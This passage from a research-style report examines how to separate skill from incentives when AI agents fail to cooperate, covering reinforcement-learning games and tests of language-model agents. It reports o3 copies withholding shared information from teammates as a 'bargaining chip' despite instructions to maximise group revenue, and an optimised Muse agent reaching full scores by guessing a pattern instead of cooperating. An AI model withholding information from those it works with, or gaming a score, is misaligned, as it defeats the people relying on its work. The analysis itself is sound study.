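The returns come from Guo and colleagues. The last column applies the split between skill and incentives, using the highest return in each row as the best total.

### Applying the split

In Coop Mining, the highest of the five average returns is 741, and the selfish agents reached 446, a shortfall of 295. The common reward recovered 280 of that, so incentives account for about 95% of the shortfall and skill for 5%. The remaining 15-point gap between the common-reward setting and the best setting may be noise, since returns in these two settings had standard deviations of 7 and 9 across training runs. The highest of five averages is also likely to be slightly inflated by chance.

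The 95% probably overstates how much the miners' interests conflict. Mining gold resembles a Stag Hunt because it gives a high reward, but only if agents do it together. A selfish agent that could take a piece of iron should start on gold instead if the chance of getting exactly one helper is above 1/8. With a team reward based on the total, the helper's reward of 8 also counts, so the threshold falls to 1/16 if the helper gives up nothing by joining. The team reward therefore makes coordination easier as well as removing conflict, and the incentive gap includes both effects. Some of the conflict is real, since Guo and colleagues found that when enough agents go for gold, an agent that sticks to iron can get more reward because the others leave the iron to it.

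In five of the nine games, incentives account for the whole shortfall, but only because no other setting did better than the common reward. This is weak evidence, as Gift Refinement shows. Agents in that game collect tokens worth 1 each, and a token triples when one agent gives it to another, up to twice. Selfish agents gave almost nothing away and earned 105. A group that collected the same number of tokens and passed each one on twice would earn 945. With 945 as the best total, incentives would account for only 48% of the shortfall, though agents may be unable to reach that total because finding a partner takes time and each agent can carry only 15 tokens of each grade.

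Clean Up is the most troublesome case. The selfish agents earned 0, the common-reward agents 970 and the best group 1780. The split attributes 810 points of the 1780-point shortfall, or about 46%, to a lack of skill. Yet the best group used the same algorithm in the same game and differed only in its mixture of rewards, which still left its members with partly conflicting interests. Agents of this kind can therefore learn to earn at least 1780 together, and 970 is only what they learned to earn from a common reward.

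If 1780 is the true competence baseline, incentives account for all of the known shortfall. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because 1780 would be both the baseline and the best total, and the difference between them, which is meant to measure the shortfall due to skill, would be zero whatever the agents did. A tester needs a best total from another source, such as a hand-written policy.

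### Why is a team reward hard to learn from?

Suppose one of seven agents turns left and finds an apple. With an individual reward, it immediately receives 1 and becomes more likely to turn left in the same situation. With a team reward, its reward combines the apple with whatever the other six earned at that moment. If they earned less than usual, the agent's reward falls and it becomes less likely to turn left, although turning left was right. The agent needs many more tries before the variation in the others' earnings averages out.

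By a rough calculation, an agent trained on the sum of seven agents' rewards needs about seven times as many tries to learn that picking an apple earns reward as it would if trained on its own reward alone. If each agent's reward varies by chance, independently of the others' and by the same amount, the sum has seven times the variance of a single reward. The number of tries needed to detect an effect of a given size grows in proportion to that variance.

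Reward exchange reduces this problem. With n agents and an exchange ratio of q, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)q² times that of an individual reward. But an agent also has to learn that cleaning the river increases its reward. Most of the benefit of cleaning goes to others, and the agent receives only q times that benefit, so it needs (1 + (n − 1)q²)/q² tries. For seven agents, the numbers are as follows:

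| Exchange ratio | Relative tries to learn an action that helps the agent itself | Relative tries to learn an action that helps only others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never learned |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |

Moving from a common reward to a ratio of 0.5 makes picking almost three times as easy to learn and cleaning somewhat harder, which may be why the Clean Up agents did best at that ratio. The calculation is only a rough one, because agents' rewards are not independent and PPO compares each reward with a prediction, which removes some of the noise. It also ignores the delay between cleaning and reward, since the apples appear later and somebody then has to pick them.

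An agent may also learn to do nothing. Suppose six agents pick 60 apples while the seventh stands in a corner. If each agent's reward is the team average, all seven receive about 8.6. As the six improve, the idle agent's reward also rises, and the algorithm gives some credit to standing in the corner. If the idle agent tries picking and takes an apple that a partner was about to take, the total doesn't change and the agent learns nothing. If it takes the last apple in a patch, the total falls and the agent learns to stay away.

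Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, but in a common-interest game this kind of idleness is a failure to learn rather than free riding, because the agent lowers its own reward by standing still. If it could add 10 apples by working, everybody's reward, including its own, would rise from 8.6 to 10. With an individual reward, the same agent would go from 0 to 10, so the benefit of working would be much easier to learn.

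Leibo and colleagues suspected that some agents were lazy in their chemistry games, where players carry molecules around to keep reactions going. In one of these games, prosocial agents trained with V-MPO, another of the three algorithms, averaged 84 each with their usual partners but 3 when copies of a single agent filled every place. The average for selfish agents fell only from 178 to 138. Some of the prosocial agents must have depended heavily on the others, though they may have been specialized rather than lazy.

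### Finding a better baseline

The simplest remedy is to train groups at several reward-exchange ratios and use the best return as the competence baseline. In Clean Up, this would raise the baseline from 970 to 1780. That figure is still a lower bound, because agents that exchange only part of their rewards have some reason to let others do the cleaning.

Willis and colleagues also found that some self-interest helps, in the paper that measured how much of its reward an agent can keep before cooperation fails. In their version of Clean Up, seven agents did best when they kept a quarter of their rewards, the same share as in Guo and colleagues' best group. They earned 4613 on average, compared with 4313 when they kept 18%, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents knew how to clean and pick before they met each other, which may be why a blurred reward did them less harm.

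The agents had learned this alone. Willis and colleagues first trained a single agent in each game and then added the others one at a time. In Clean Up, they slowed the growth of both apples and pollution to suit the smaller groups, because one agent can't keep up with the normal rate of pollution.

In Commons Harvest, this gradual approach shows the group size at which cooperation fails. Groups of two to four selfish agents conserved the apples in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches early, so nothing grew back and the return collapsed.

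An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple but bears only part of the loss. Suppose leaving the apple would produce F more apples later, which n agents would share equally. An agent that takes it gains one apple and loses F/n later apples, so a selfish agent would take it when n is greater than F. If F were 4.5, a selfish agent would leave the apple in a group of four and take it in a group of five.

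The agents had already learned to pick with restraint in smaller groups on the same map, so ignorance of how apples grow can't explain the collapse. Crowding could still have made coordination harder, so Willis and colleagues kept the group at seven and continued training the same agents while lowering the share of its own reward that each agent kept. The group averaged 208 apples when agents kept 46% and 295 when they kept 33%, with large differences between repetitions. At 29% it reached 540, and all five repetitions had recovered. The group size and map had not changed, so the recovery suggests that incentives caused the collapse.

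This is closer to an experiment with people than training two groups from scratch, because the same agents play under both rules. But as in experiments with people, the later conditions come after more practice. To check whether this mattered, Willis and colleagues started again from agents that had only played alone and trained separate groups on different rewards. The groups that shared enough of their rewards cooperated, while those that kept all of their own did not, so practice alone did not explain the cooperation.

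Better training can also raise the selfish group's score. In the mushroom game described earlier, eating the green mushrooms, which reward everybody, is in an agent's own long-term interest. Selfish agents that started training in a full group of five almost never learned this and ate the red ones instead. Selfish agents that started alone did learn it, because a green mushroom gives a reward of 2 to a single player but only 0.4 to each of five. They kept eating green mushrooms as the group grew, so sharing rewards could improve their score very little.

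A tester who had trained only full groups would have found low returns with individual rewards and might have blamed selfishness. The Mushrooms result of Guo and colleagues could contain the same mistake, because they did not build up the groups gradually. Their selfish agents earned 232 and their common-reward agents 398. However, the rules of their game differ in several ways, such as how each colour grows back, so selfish agents may face a stronger conflict there.

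The settings of the learning algorithm, such as how quickly an agent changes its behaviour, also affect the comparison. Willis and colleagues chose their settings in the single-player version, where a higher reward can only mean better play. In the full group, a setting may produce a high return because it makes agents too clumsy to exploit each other. When choosing settings for Clean Up, they also capped the pollution so that any cleaning made some apples grow. Otherwise an agent would have had to clean for a long time before seeing any result.

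#### Value decomposition and central critics

Other remedies keep the team reward and try to estimate each agent's contribution. Value decomposition networks learn a separate value for each agent's action, so that the values add up to the team's expected return. If two agents collect 10 apples together, and the first alone would collect 6 and the second alone 4, the method can learn values of 6 and 4. Each agent then picks its own highest-valued action, which also maximizes the sum.

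Value decomposition works less well when the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. In Clean Up, a third cleaner may add hundreds of apples and a lone cleaner none, but a simple sum has to give cleaning the same value in both cases. Guo and colleagues found that value decomposition did better than independent PPO with individual rewards in Coins, Mushrooms, the Prisoner's Dilemma and all three versions of Harvest. They don't list Clean Up, Coop Mining or Gift Refinement among its successes, and they think the simple sum limits it in harder games. Beating selfish agents is also weak evidence for a method that trains on the team's reward. To improve the control, it would have to beat ordinary training on a common reward.

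MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups, uses a central critic, a network that receives every agent's observations during training and predicts how well the group will do. A good prediction lets each agent discount changes in the reward that its partners caused. MAPPO did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms, but it did worse than independent PPO with a common reward in Gift Refinement and the partnership version of Harvest. Guo and colleagues suggest that the critic has too much information to process, which makes training less stable.

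#### Smaller teams

Smaller teams also make the reward clearer, since an agent in a team of three has to average out the luck of two partners instead of five. This may be why six agents in the river game earned more in teams of two or three than as a single team. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* found that the smaller teams tended to settle on two cleaners and four pickers, while the single team usually had too many cleaners. With three teams of two, one team did no cleaning and relied on the other two to do it. In a typical run with six independent agents, five relied on a single cleaner.

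A result in the same paper should make testers cautious about crediting smaller teams with better coordination. Thirty agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, and each could see which team its partner belonged to. An agent that cooperated lost 1 unit of reward, and its partner gained 2 in some runs and 5 in others. With five teams of six, agents cooperated with their teammates in both cases. They defected against outsiders when the partner's gain was 2 but cooperated with them when it was 5, although their own team still lost 1 each time.

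The paper describes this as a cooperative convention that emerged between teams, but it could also be a failure of credit assignment. An agent that defects against an outsider saves its team 1, and a sixth of that reaches the agent. When the benefit is 5, the teammates' rewards vary much more widely, so the small saving is harder to notice. A shared reward can hide the gain from defecting as well as the gain from cooperating, and agents that miss the gain from defecting will look more cooperative than their incentives warrant.

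### Why is a preference for equal shares not a common interest?

Some researchers give agents a preference about how rewards are divided, instead of a team reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how much weight people give to their own and others' outcomes. They express it as an angle,

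θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° when an agent gets all the reward, 45° when it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° when the others get all the reward. Each agent has a target angle and is trained on what it earns in the game minus a penalty that grows as the actual angle gets further from the target.

McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 45° prosocial. Leibo and colleagues use the same word for agents trained on the group's average reward, which is a very different incentive. Suppose one of seven agents cleans the river while the other six pick 10 apples each. With a team reward, the cleaner receives the average of 8.6, the same as everyone else. A cleaner with a target of 45° earns nothing from the game and also receives a penalty, because its actual angle is 90°. It therefore has even less reason to clean than a selfish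 agent. The penalty depends only on proportions, so it is the same whether all seven agents earn 1 apple or 10.

In Cleanup, agents with a target of 45°, an equal split, did far worse than agents with a target of 90°. Their average return was 1.1, compared with 563.8, in the game of McKee and colleagues, and 51, compared with 1411, in the version that Guo and colleagues built. An equal split does much better in Coins, where each of two players earns 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. The best outcome there is for each player to collect its own colour, which is also fair, and agents with a target of 45° earned 160 out of a best return of 164.

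If a tester used the 45° agents as the control in Clean Up, the competence baseline would be 51. With a best total of 1780, lack of skill would then appear to explain 97% of the shortfall, when the real obstacle was the agents' aversion to unequal work.

A target of 90° is not a common interest either, because such an agent is penalized for earning anything itself while the others also earn. In the open version of Harvest, these agents had a return of 255, compared with 420 for agents with a common reward. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may all leave apples for others, so that nobody picks them. In Clean Up, however, the 90° agents beat the common-reward agents by 1411 to 970, perhaps because the link between their own actions and their reward was clearer.

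Mixed groups did better still in the Cleanup game of McKee and colleagues. Populations whose targets varied around an average of 75° had a return of 1939, more than three times that of populations in which every agent had a 90° target. Different targets give agents a reason to take different roles, which may help them divide the work. In HarvestPatch, a game about restraint where everyone can do the same job, the uniform 90° populations did better, with a return of 1553 against 1168 for the mixed populations.

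A target of 0° also differs from ordinary selfishness, because it penalizes the agent whenever the others earn something and so gives it a reason to keep them poor. Gold in Coop Mining pays every miner the same, so two miners who share it are well away from 0°. Agents with this target had a return of 210 in that game, less than half the 446 that Guo and colleagues found with plain individual rewards. The gap in return between the two ends of the scale was 437, compared with 280 between individual and common rewards.

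## What do tests on language-model agents show?

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives the same language models the same task with both individual and fully pooled payoffs, although this should be easy to do because testers can change a model's reward just by changing the prompt. Several studies supply part of the comparison. The most ambitious, by Yadav and colleagues, tries to separate willingness to cooperate from ability by letting software take over part of each agent's job.

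### Ten agents and a hundred facts

In this game, ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company's 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, start out divided among the copies. Each copy always has two tasks. Each task needs four particular pieces and earns $10,000. A public directory lists which copy holds each piece. Copies lose nothing by sharing, and every copy is instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

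The table compares each model's output with the 204 tasks completed by a simple script. It also shows how often the copies answered requests truthfully and how often they submitted a task when they held all four of its pieces.

| Model | Output, unaided | Requests automated | Answers automated | Requests answered, unaided | Ready tasks submitted, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% | 100% |
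| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% | 68% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% | 11% |

A response rate above 100% means copies also sent information nobody had asked for. All eight models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models that have since replaced them.

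Most of the ranking held when Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 copies. The script then completed 400 tasks, while o3 completed 18% of that number and o3-mini 47%. DeepSeek-R1's results varied more. It fell to 20% in the larger group, and with ten copies it reached 76% of the script's total over 10 rounds, 46% over 20 and 68% over 30. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because there is no obvious reason why the 20-round game should be the hardest, and each unaided figure in the table is an average of only five runs.

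### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues treat any remaining shortfall as a failure to cooperate when software makes the requests, and as a lack of competence when software answers them.

o3 gives the most striking result. It rises from 17% to 95% when software answers, but reaches only 15% when software asks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can do the work and mostly fail because they don't share. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 show the opposite pattern, since both exceed 90% once software does the asking.

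o3-mini's output falls by two thirds when software makes the requests, which is a problem for this method because that change should only help. If each copy answered the same share of requests as before, it would supply more information, because the software would never omit a request.

The appendix doesn't explain the fall, but it gives some clues. When requests were automatic, o3-mini answered 77% of them, down from 95%. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks that were ready, down from 95%, so something about the new version made it worse at earning money for itself. Unwillingness to share can't explain this second drop, because a copy that holds all four pieces needs nothing more from anyone, and submitting the task adds $10,000 to its own earnings as well as the group's.

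Together, the two changes are large enough to account for the fall in output. If every task needed four answers and nobody repeated a request, the chance of getting all four would drop from 80% to 34%. Combined with the lower submission rate, that would cut output from 103 tasks to about 28, compared with the actual figure of 35.

Even the drop in o3-mini's response rate is uncertain, because another appendix table lists the rate as 70.5% in what seems to be the same unaided game. By that figure, o3-mini answered slightly more often when software made the requests.

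One possible cause is that a copy handling a stream of requests may lose track of its own tasks. The number of messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, mostly because the copies completed fewer tasks. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 450 messages per run before and 820 after, so the total number of messages less than doubled.

o3 has the same trouble even without automatic requests. Unaided, it submitted only 45% of its ready tasks, so about 77 tasks must have become ready for it to complete 34. Submitting all of them would have more than doubled its output without any extra sharing. Yadav and colleagues first describe this as a problem with carrying out tasks, but later class o3 among the models whose main failure is cooperation.

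Automatic answers remove the choice to withhold, but they also remove the work of reading requests, finding the right pieces and sending them to the right colleague. A score of 95% therefore shows that o3 can ask and submit when it has little else to do, but it may still struggle to do both while answering requests from nine colleagues. A fairer test would keep that work, for example by making each copy prepare its answers and then having software send the correct pieces whatever the copy decided.

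Slow answers can also look like unwillingness. The script takes two rounds per task. If the copies took four, they would complete about 100 tasks, almost exactly as many as o3-mini did. According to the main table, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and submitted 95% of ready tasks, so late requests or late answers could explain most of its shortfall without any refusal to help.

The separation works better for models that score well when software sends the requests, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash, because they must be willing and able to answer most of them. A low score is harder to interpret because it could reflect withholding, overload or delay.

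### Can a bonus reveal unwillingness?

Yadav and colleagues tested the sharing bonus and the explicit instructions described earlier, and also ran the game with the other copies' earnings hidden. The sharing bonus was $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of truthful information. The table again gives output as a share of the script's 204 tasks.

| Model | Unaided | Sharing bonus | Explicit instructions | Earnings hidden |
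|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 67% | 82% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 67% | 77% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 33% | 37% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 49% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 7% | 10% | 12% |

A small bonus for sharing raised o3's output by 191%, far more than instructions did, but only part of that gain is evidence that o3 had been unwilling to share. Its response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%, even though the bonus didn't reward submission. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the number of tasks that became ready rose by two thirds, from 77 to 129, and better submission accounted for the rest of the gain. Perhaps copies that stopped bargaining over information had more attention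 left for their tasks, but the totals can't confirm this.

Hiding earnings tests for rivalry. If copies hold back because they want to finish ahead, they should share more when they can't see the score. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and o3-mini's by 29%, which is consistent with rivalry. However, the change also removed system notices and each copy's record of its own earlier thoughts, so rivalry is only one possible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse without this information, but the fall was no larger than the uncertainty in its average, which was 22 tasks either way.

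### What did the copies write?

Each copy wrote a private note before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the copy's own tasks first. They found it in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 copy wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The rules didn't call for trade, since a sender keeps any information it sends.

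This is the best evidence that o3's failure was partly due to motive, but the notes may be rationalisations. The keyword search also counts "leverage" on its own as a match, so a copy that planned to "leverage the directory" would count as planning to defect. In addition, the notes carry over from round to round and the copies can read each other's offers, so one early decision to trade could spread through the group and appear in hundreds of notes.

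Yadav and colleagues class o3-mini with o3 as a model that fails to cooperate, but only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contain language about withholding. It still did badly in the runs that produced these notes, which averaged 27 tasks, compared with 103 in the main experiment.

### Neither half of a matched pair

Even if the test perfectly separated asking from answering, it would not measure the incentive gap. The game isn't a common-interest control, because payoffs are private rather than pooled and a copy's own payoff doesn't change when it shares. The test also has no mixed-motive version, in which sharing would cost the sender something. Charging senders $1,000 for each piece would create one, since supplying all four pieces for a task would cost them $4,000 and allow a colleague to earn $10,000.

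*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) compares two versions of a task in which agents divide ten points between two others, one from their own group and one from another group. In the first version, the agent receives no points regardless of its decision. In the second, it can also keep points for itself. The versions are otherwise identical. Comparing them could show how much the chance of private gain changes an agent's generosity, but not how well the agents would do with a shared reward, because neither version has one.

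### Changing who gets the reward

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) contains the closest thing to a matched pair. Economists use "moral hazard" to describe a situation in which one person bears the burden of an effort that mostly benefits others, who can't easily see it. In this game, each of two agents must choose an option for its own case, and one of the options is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a small job of its own. It can then post a warning.

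In the main test of incentives, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the agent's decision to pay always led to success and its refusal always led to failure. Success was worth 1 in total, and the small job was worth 0.35. Malenfant varied the fee, k, and the agent's share of the prize, α, with the rest going to the partner. An agent that pays gets α − k from the prize, while one that does the small job gets 0.35. A selfish agent should therefore pay if

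α > 0.35 + k.

Paying gains the two players a total of 1 − 0.35 − k, or 0.65 − k, however they divide the prize. With a fee of 0.10, they gain 0.55 between them if the agent pays, but a selfish agent will pay only if its share is above 0.45. Changing the share moves reward from one player to the other without changing the task or the players' total, as a matched pair requires.

Three of the five leading 2026 models that Malenfant tested in this way changed their behaviour close to the predicted threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 405 decisions in each of two cases. It never paid when paying would have left it 0.05 worse off, and always paid when paying would have left it 0.05 better off. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra never paid in the first case and paid in 404 of 405 decisions in the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 paid 15% of the time just below the threshold and always paid just above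 it.

Lack of skill can't explain Sol's refusals, because Sol took the helpful action every time once its share was large enough, and it ranked the payoffs correctly whenever Malenfant asked. But the test gave Sol its private payoff as the objective, so its behaviour may show only that it follows instructions.

Anthropic's Fable 5 also understood the payoffs perfectly, but paid in 98% of the cases where it would have earned more by refusing. Opus paid in 46% of such cases. Their written explanations sometimes mention the loss and describe preventing the partner's unsafe choice as more important. The payments could reflect a general willingness to help or a narrower response to the word "unsafe". Opus's behavior is especially puzzling because it must have paid more often when its share was far too small than when it was slightly too small.

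Neither giving one agent the whole prize nor splitting it equally quite makes this experiment a common-interest control. An agent that receives the whole prize should pay whenever the fee is below 0.65, which is also best for the pair, but its partner gains nothing from the prize. When the prize is split equally, the fee and the lost job still fall on one agent, so a selfish agent should pay only if the fee is below 0.15. To give both players the same payoff, Malenfant would have had to pool the fee and the small job as well.

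#### The same models with real partners

Malenfant also had two copies of each model play the full game, in which both must pay, post a correct warning and act on the warning they receive. With a fee of 0.10, the success rate was 100% for Sol, 78% for Opus, 22% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 0% for Fable. Fable paid in only 27% of its decisions, although it had almost always paid when its partner was a script.

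If the two players split the prize equally, each gets 0.55 when both pay and 0.35 when both do their small jobs. If one pays and the other does the small job, the payer loses 0.10 and the other gets 0.50. This is a Stag Hunt, so Fable may have refused because it doubted that its partner would pay. It also had trouble with the procedure, since fewer than half of its responses followed the required format.

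Sol looked less selfish in the full game. By Malenfant's calculation, a selfish player should stop paying once the fee passes 0.15, even if its partner pays. The pair does better if both pay until the fee reaches 0.30. Sol still paid 70% of the time at 0.30 and stopped almost completely at 0.40. Its choices therefore followed the pair's interest in the full game and its own interest in the scripted test, perhaps because only the scripted test stated its private payoff.

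A group can also score highly without cooperating. Malenfant used software to rewrite Muse's instructions until its score improved. Success rose from 22% to 100%, but Muse almost stopped paying for information. It had learned that the most attractive option was always unsafe, so it could avoid the danger without a warning. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A tester who used the 100% score as a baseline for competence would have measured how well the agents guessed, because they no longer had to work together.

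### Different tasks for different motives

Another approach is to give the same models some tasks with a shared goal and others with conflicting interests. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts four experiments from research on how people work together remotely and tests OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and two open models, Qwen3.6 and Llama-4.

In two of the tasks, the agents have a common goal. In Hidden Profile, three agents choose the best candidate for a job, but each has only part of the information, and the facts they all have favour the wrong person. In the Map Task, a guide describes a route that a follower has to draw. DayTrader is a social dilemma. Money that an agent invests alone doubles, while money in the group pot triples and is split equally. In a group of three, a dollar in the pot returns only one dollar to each agent, including the investor.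 The highest earner in each round after the first also gets a $90 bonus.

| Model | Hidden Profile: correct votes | Map Task: route accuracy | DayTrader: investments in the group pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0.52 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 67% | 0.52 | 0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Llama-4 | 0% | 0.05 | 61% |

These results don't show that GPT-5.5 is able but unwilling to cooperate, or that Llama-4 is willing but unskilled. The DayTrader prompt tells agents to maximise their own balance, so GPT-5.5 was following instructions, and Llama-4 may have misunderstood the incentives. Sharing clues about a candidate also takes different skills from deciding how much to invest, so success at one doesn't provide a baseline for competence at the other.

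The sample is probably very small, too. Chen and colleagues don't state how many sessions they ran, but every accuracy in Hidden Profile is a multiple of one third, as it would be with a single session of three voters.

DayTrader also shows that earnings depend on more than cooperation. Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.5 both invested almost entirely alone, yet Qwen3.6 finished with an average of 3,850 and GPT-5.5 with 2,803. They must have differed in how much or how often they invested. A control in which everyone received the group's average would show how much of the poor result came from these investment choices and how much from conflicting motives.

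Chen and colleagues added to some agents' prompts advice from research on teamwork, such as checking that others have understood and agreeing on the goal before the method. In the dilemma, Claude's investments in the group pot rose from 0% to 83%, and its average wealth rose from 3,436 to 5,143. In Hidden Profile, its accuracy stayed at zero. The advice may have taught Claude to coordinate its investments, or it may have suggested that the group's result mattered more, despite the instruction to maximise its own result.

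Communication doesn't always lead to cooperation. In one failed DayTrader session, agents told one another that they planned to invest alone, and each took this as confirmation that it should do the same. They had reached a clear common understanding, so they would have scored full marks on a test of whether they could agree on a plan.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) keeps the task more constant. Agents play industry, government, activists and consumers, and each chooses between two actions. In some scenarios, the best choice for each player harms society, while in others it also benefits society. But the conflict scenarios use an economic story and the aligned ones an environmental story, so any difference in behaviour could come from the story.

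### Coordination games beside dilemmas

Simple matrix games avoid most of these differences in skill, since the player only has to read a small table and choose an action. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tests thirteen models, including two from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It scores pairs of copies of the same model. A score of 1 means the pair reached the best possible total, 0 means it did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both copies play the same way, and a negative score means it did worse than that equilibrium.

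Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, including pure coordination and the Stag Hunt, but 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game and the battle of the sexes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a score of 0.5 would mean that the two players' combined payoff averaged 4, halfway between the totals for mutual defection (2) and mutual cooperation (6).

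Luna's results seem to show strong coordination skill and a moderate incentive gap. However, the coordination games aren't common-interest versions of the dilemmas, so they may be easier. Luna also did well in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, so conflicting motives alone don't predict where it fails.

Another difficulty is that the instructions tell each copy that its partner runs the same model. A copy that expects its partner to reason identically can ignore the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. That leaves mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each. The players then have the same interest, and even a selfish copy has a reason to cooperate. Telling agents that they face a copy can therefore turn a dilemma into something close to the common-interest control game, making the measured incentive gap small whatever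 the agents' disposition.

Knowing that the partner is a copy doesn't always help agents coordinate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two agents played a purely cooperative game in which they had to settle on the same convention without practising together. They often failed because each treated its own convention as the only natural one. They did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy in a different role. Their payoffs never conflicted, so the failures came entirely from a lack of coordination skill. Two agents running on the same model may still choose different conventions, possibly because a different role makes a different choice seem natural.

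Some models hardly respond to the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which players contribute to a fund to avoid a possible collective loss. When the risk of loss is zero, a contribution can't raise the player's own payoff, but the models contributed anyway. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of these contributions. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its fair share at high risk. When asked separately, several others could say which choice had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet they kept contributing the same amount.

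Language models that can state the payoffs correctly but don't act on them would probably show an incentive gap near zero in a matched pair, as would any agents that ignore their reward. Asking about the payoffs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the models would answer correctly.

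## How should the two versions be matched and reported?

The two versions of a game should differ only in who receives the reward. But changing the reward rule often also changes the size of the payments, what players learn about one another, and how the instructions read. Any of these can change how agents play, and a tester may mistake that change for an effect of motive.

A small delivery game shows how this happens. Four agents each have a pile of parcels to take over a steep hill. Every turn, an agent either carries one of its own parcels or helps another agent. An agent that carries alone gets over the hill one time in four, while an agent with at least one helper always succeeds. The individual version pays 10 coins to the agent that delivers a parcel. The pooled version pays 2.5 coins to each of the four agents for every parcel delivered, whoever delivers it.

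In the individual version, an agent that helps gives up 2.5 coins on average and raises its partner's expected earnings from 2.5 to 10, so a selfish agent never helps. The group does best when two agents carry and each of the others helps a different carrier. That gets two parcels over the hill every turn, or 100 in a 50-turn game. If nobody helps, the group delivers about 50.

### Reward size, information and scoreboards

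The pooled version could also pay each agent the sum, 10 coins per parcel, instead of the average, 2.5. Paying the average keeps the total payout the same as in the individual version, while paying the sum keeps the 10 coins that an agent gets for its own delivery. With n agents, the sum is n times the average, so no payment size can keep both the same.

Size matters if agents choose with some randomness. Under the logit rule, a standard model of noisy choice, an agent helps with probability

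e^(λd) / (1 + e^(λd)),

where d is the number of coins it expects to gain by helping instead of carrying, and λ is its sensitivity to payoffs. Helping a partner who would otherwise carry alone raises the group's expected earnings by 5 coins. Each agent therefore gains 1.25 under the average and 5 under the sum. If λ is 1, the same agent helps 78% of the time under the average and 99% under the sum.

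Language models can be sensitive to the size of payoffs too. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the penalties in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Across the ten scales, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 37% to 45%. The largest changes came with very small penalties. If a tester pays 1 coin per parcel and averages it over four agents, each agent gets 0.25, so results could differ between the two versions only because one uses fractions.

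To check for this, the tester can run the individual version at 10 and 40 coins per parcel and the pooled version at 2.5 and 10 coins per agent. If neither total changes much, reward size probably doesn't explain the gap.

A shared reward also gives agents information about one another. Suppose the agents work on different sides of the hill and can't see one another. In the individual version, an agent knows only about its own deliveries. In the pooled version, it receives 2.5 coins whenever anyone delivers, so it can tell how well the others are doing and whether its help worked. Pooled agents may coordinate better because they know more.

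This leak works differently for reinforcement-learning agents, which often don't receive the reward as an input when they choose an action. In the games that Guo and colleagues built, for example, an agent sees only an 11-by-11 window of the map, but a common reward also reflects apples picked outside that window. That information can shape what the agent learns, even if the agent can't use the reward to track its partners during play.

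Announcing every delivery in both versions removes the difference in information. The tester can also run the individual version with and without announcements to measure the effect of that information. Withholding all payments until the end would also equalise the information, but it would make credit assignment much harder for agents that are still learning.

A scoreboard can introduce rivalry into only one of the two versions. If the screen lists each agent's coins, it shows a ranking in the individual version and four identical numbers in the pooled one. Andreoni's students gave less when they could see their rank, and some language models produced more when they couldn't see one another's earnings. Showing only the group total in both versions avoids the problem. The tester should still show who helped whom, because players need to know this to return favours.

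### The same game under another name

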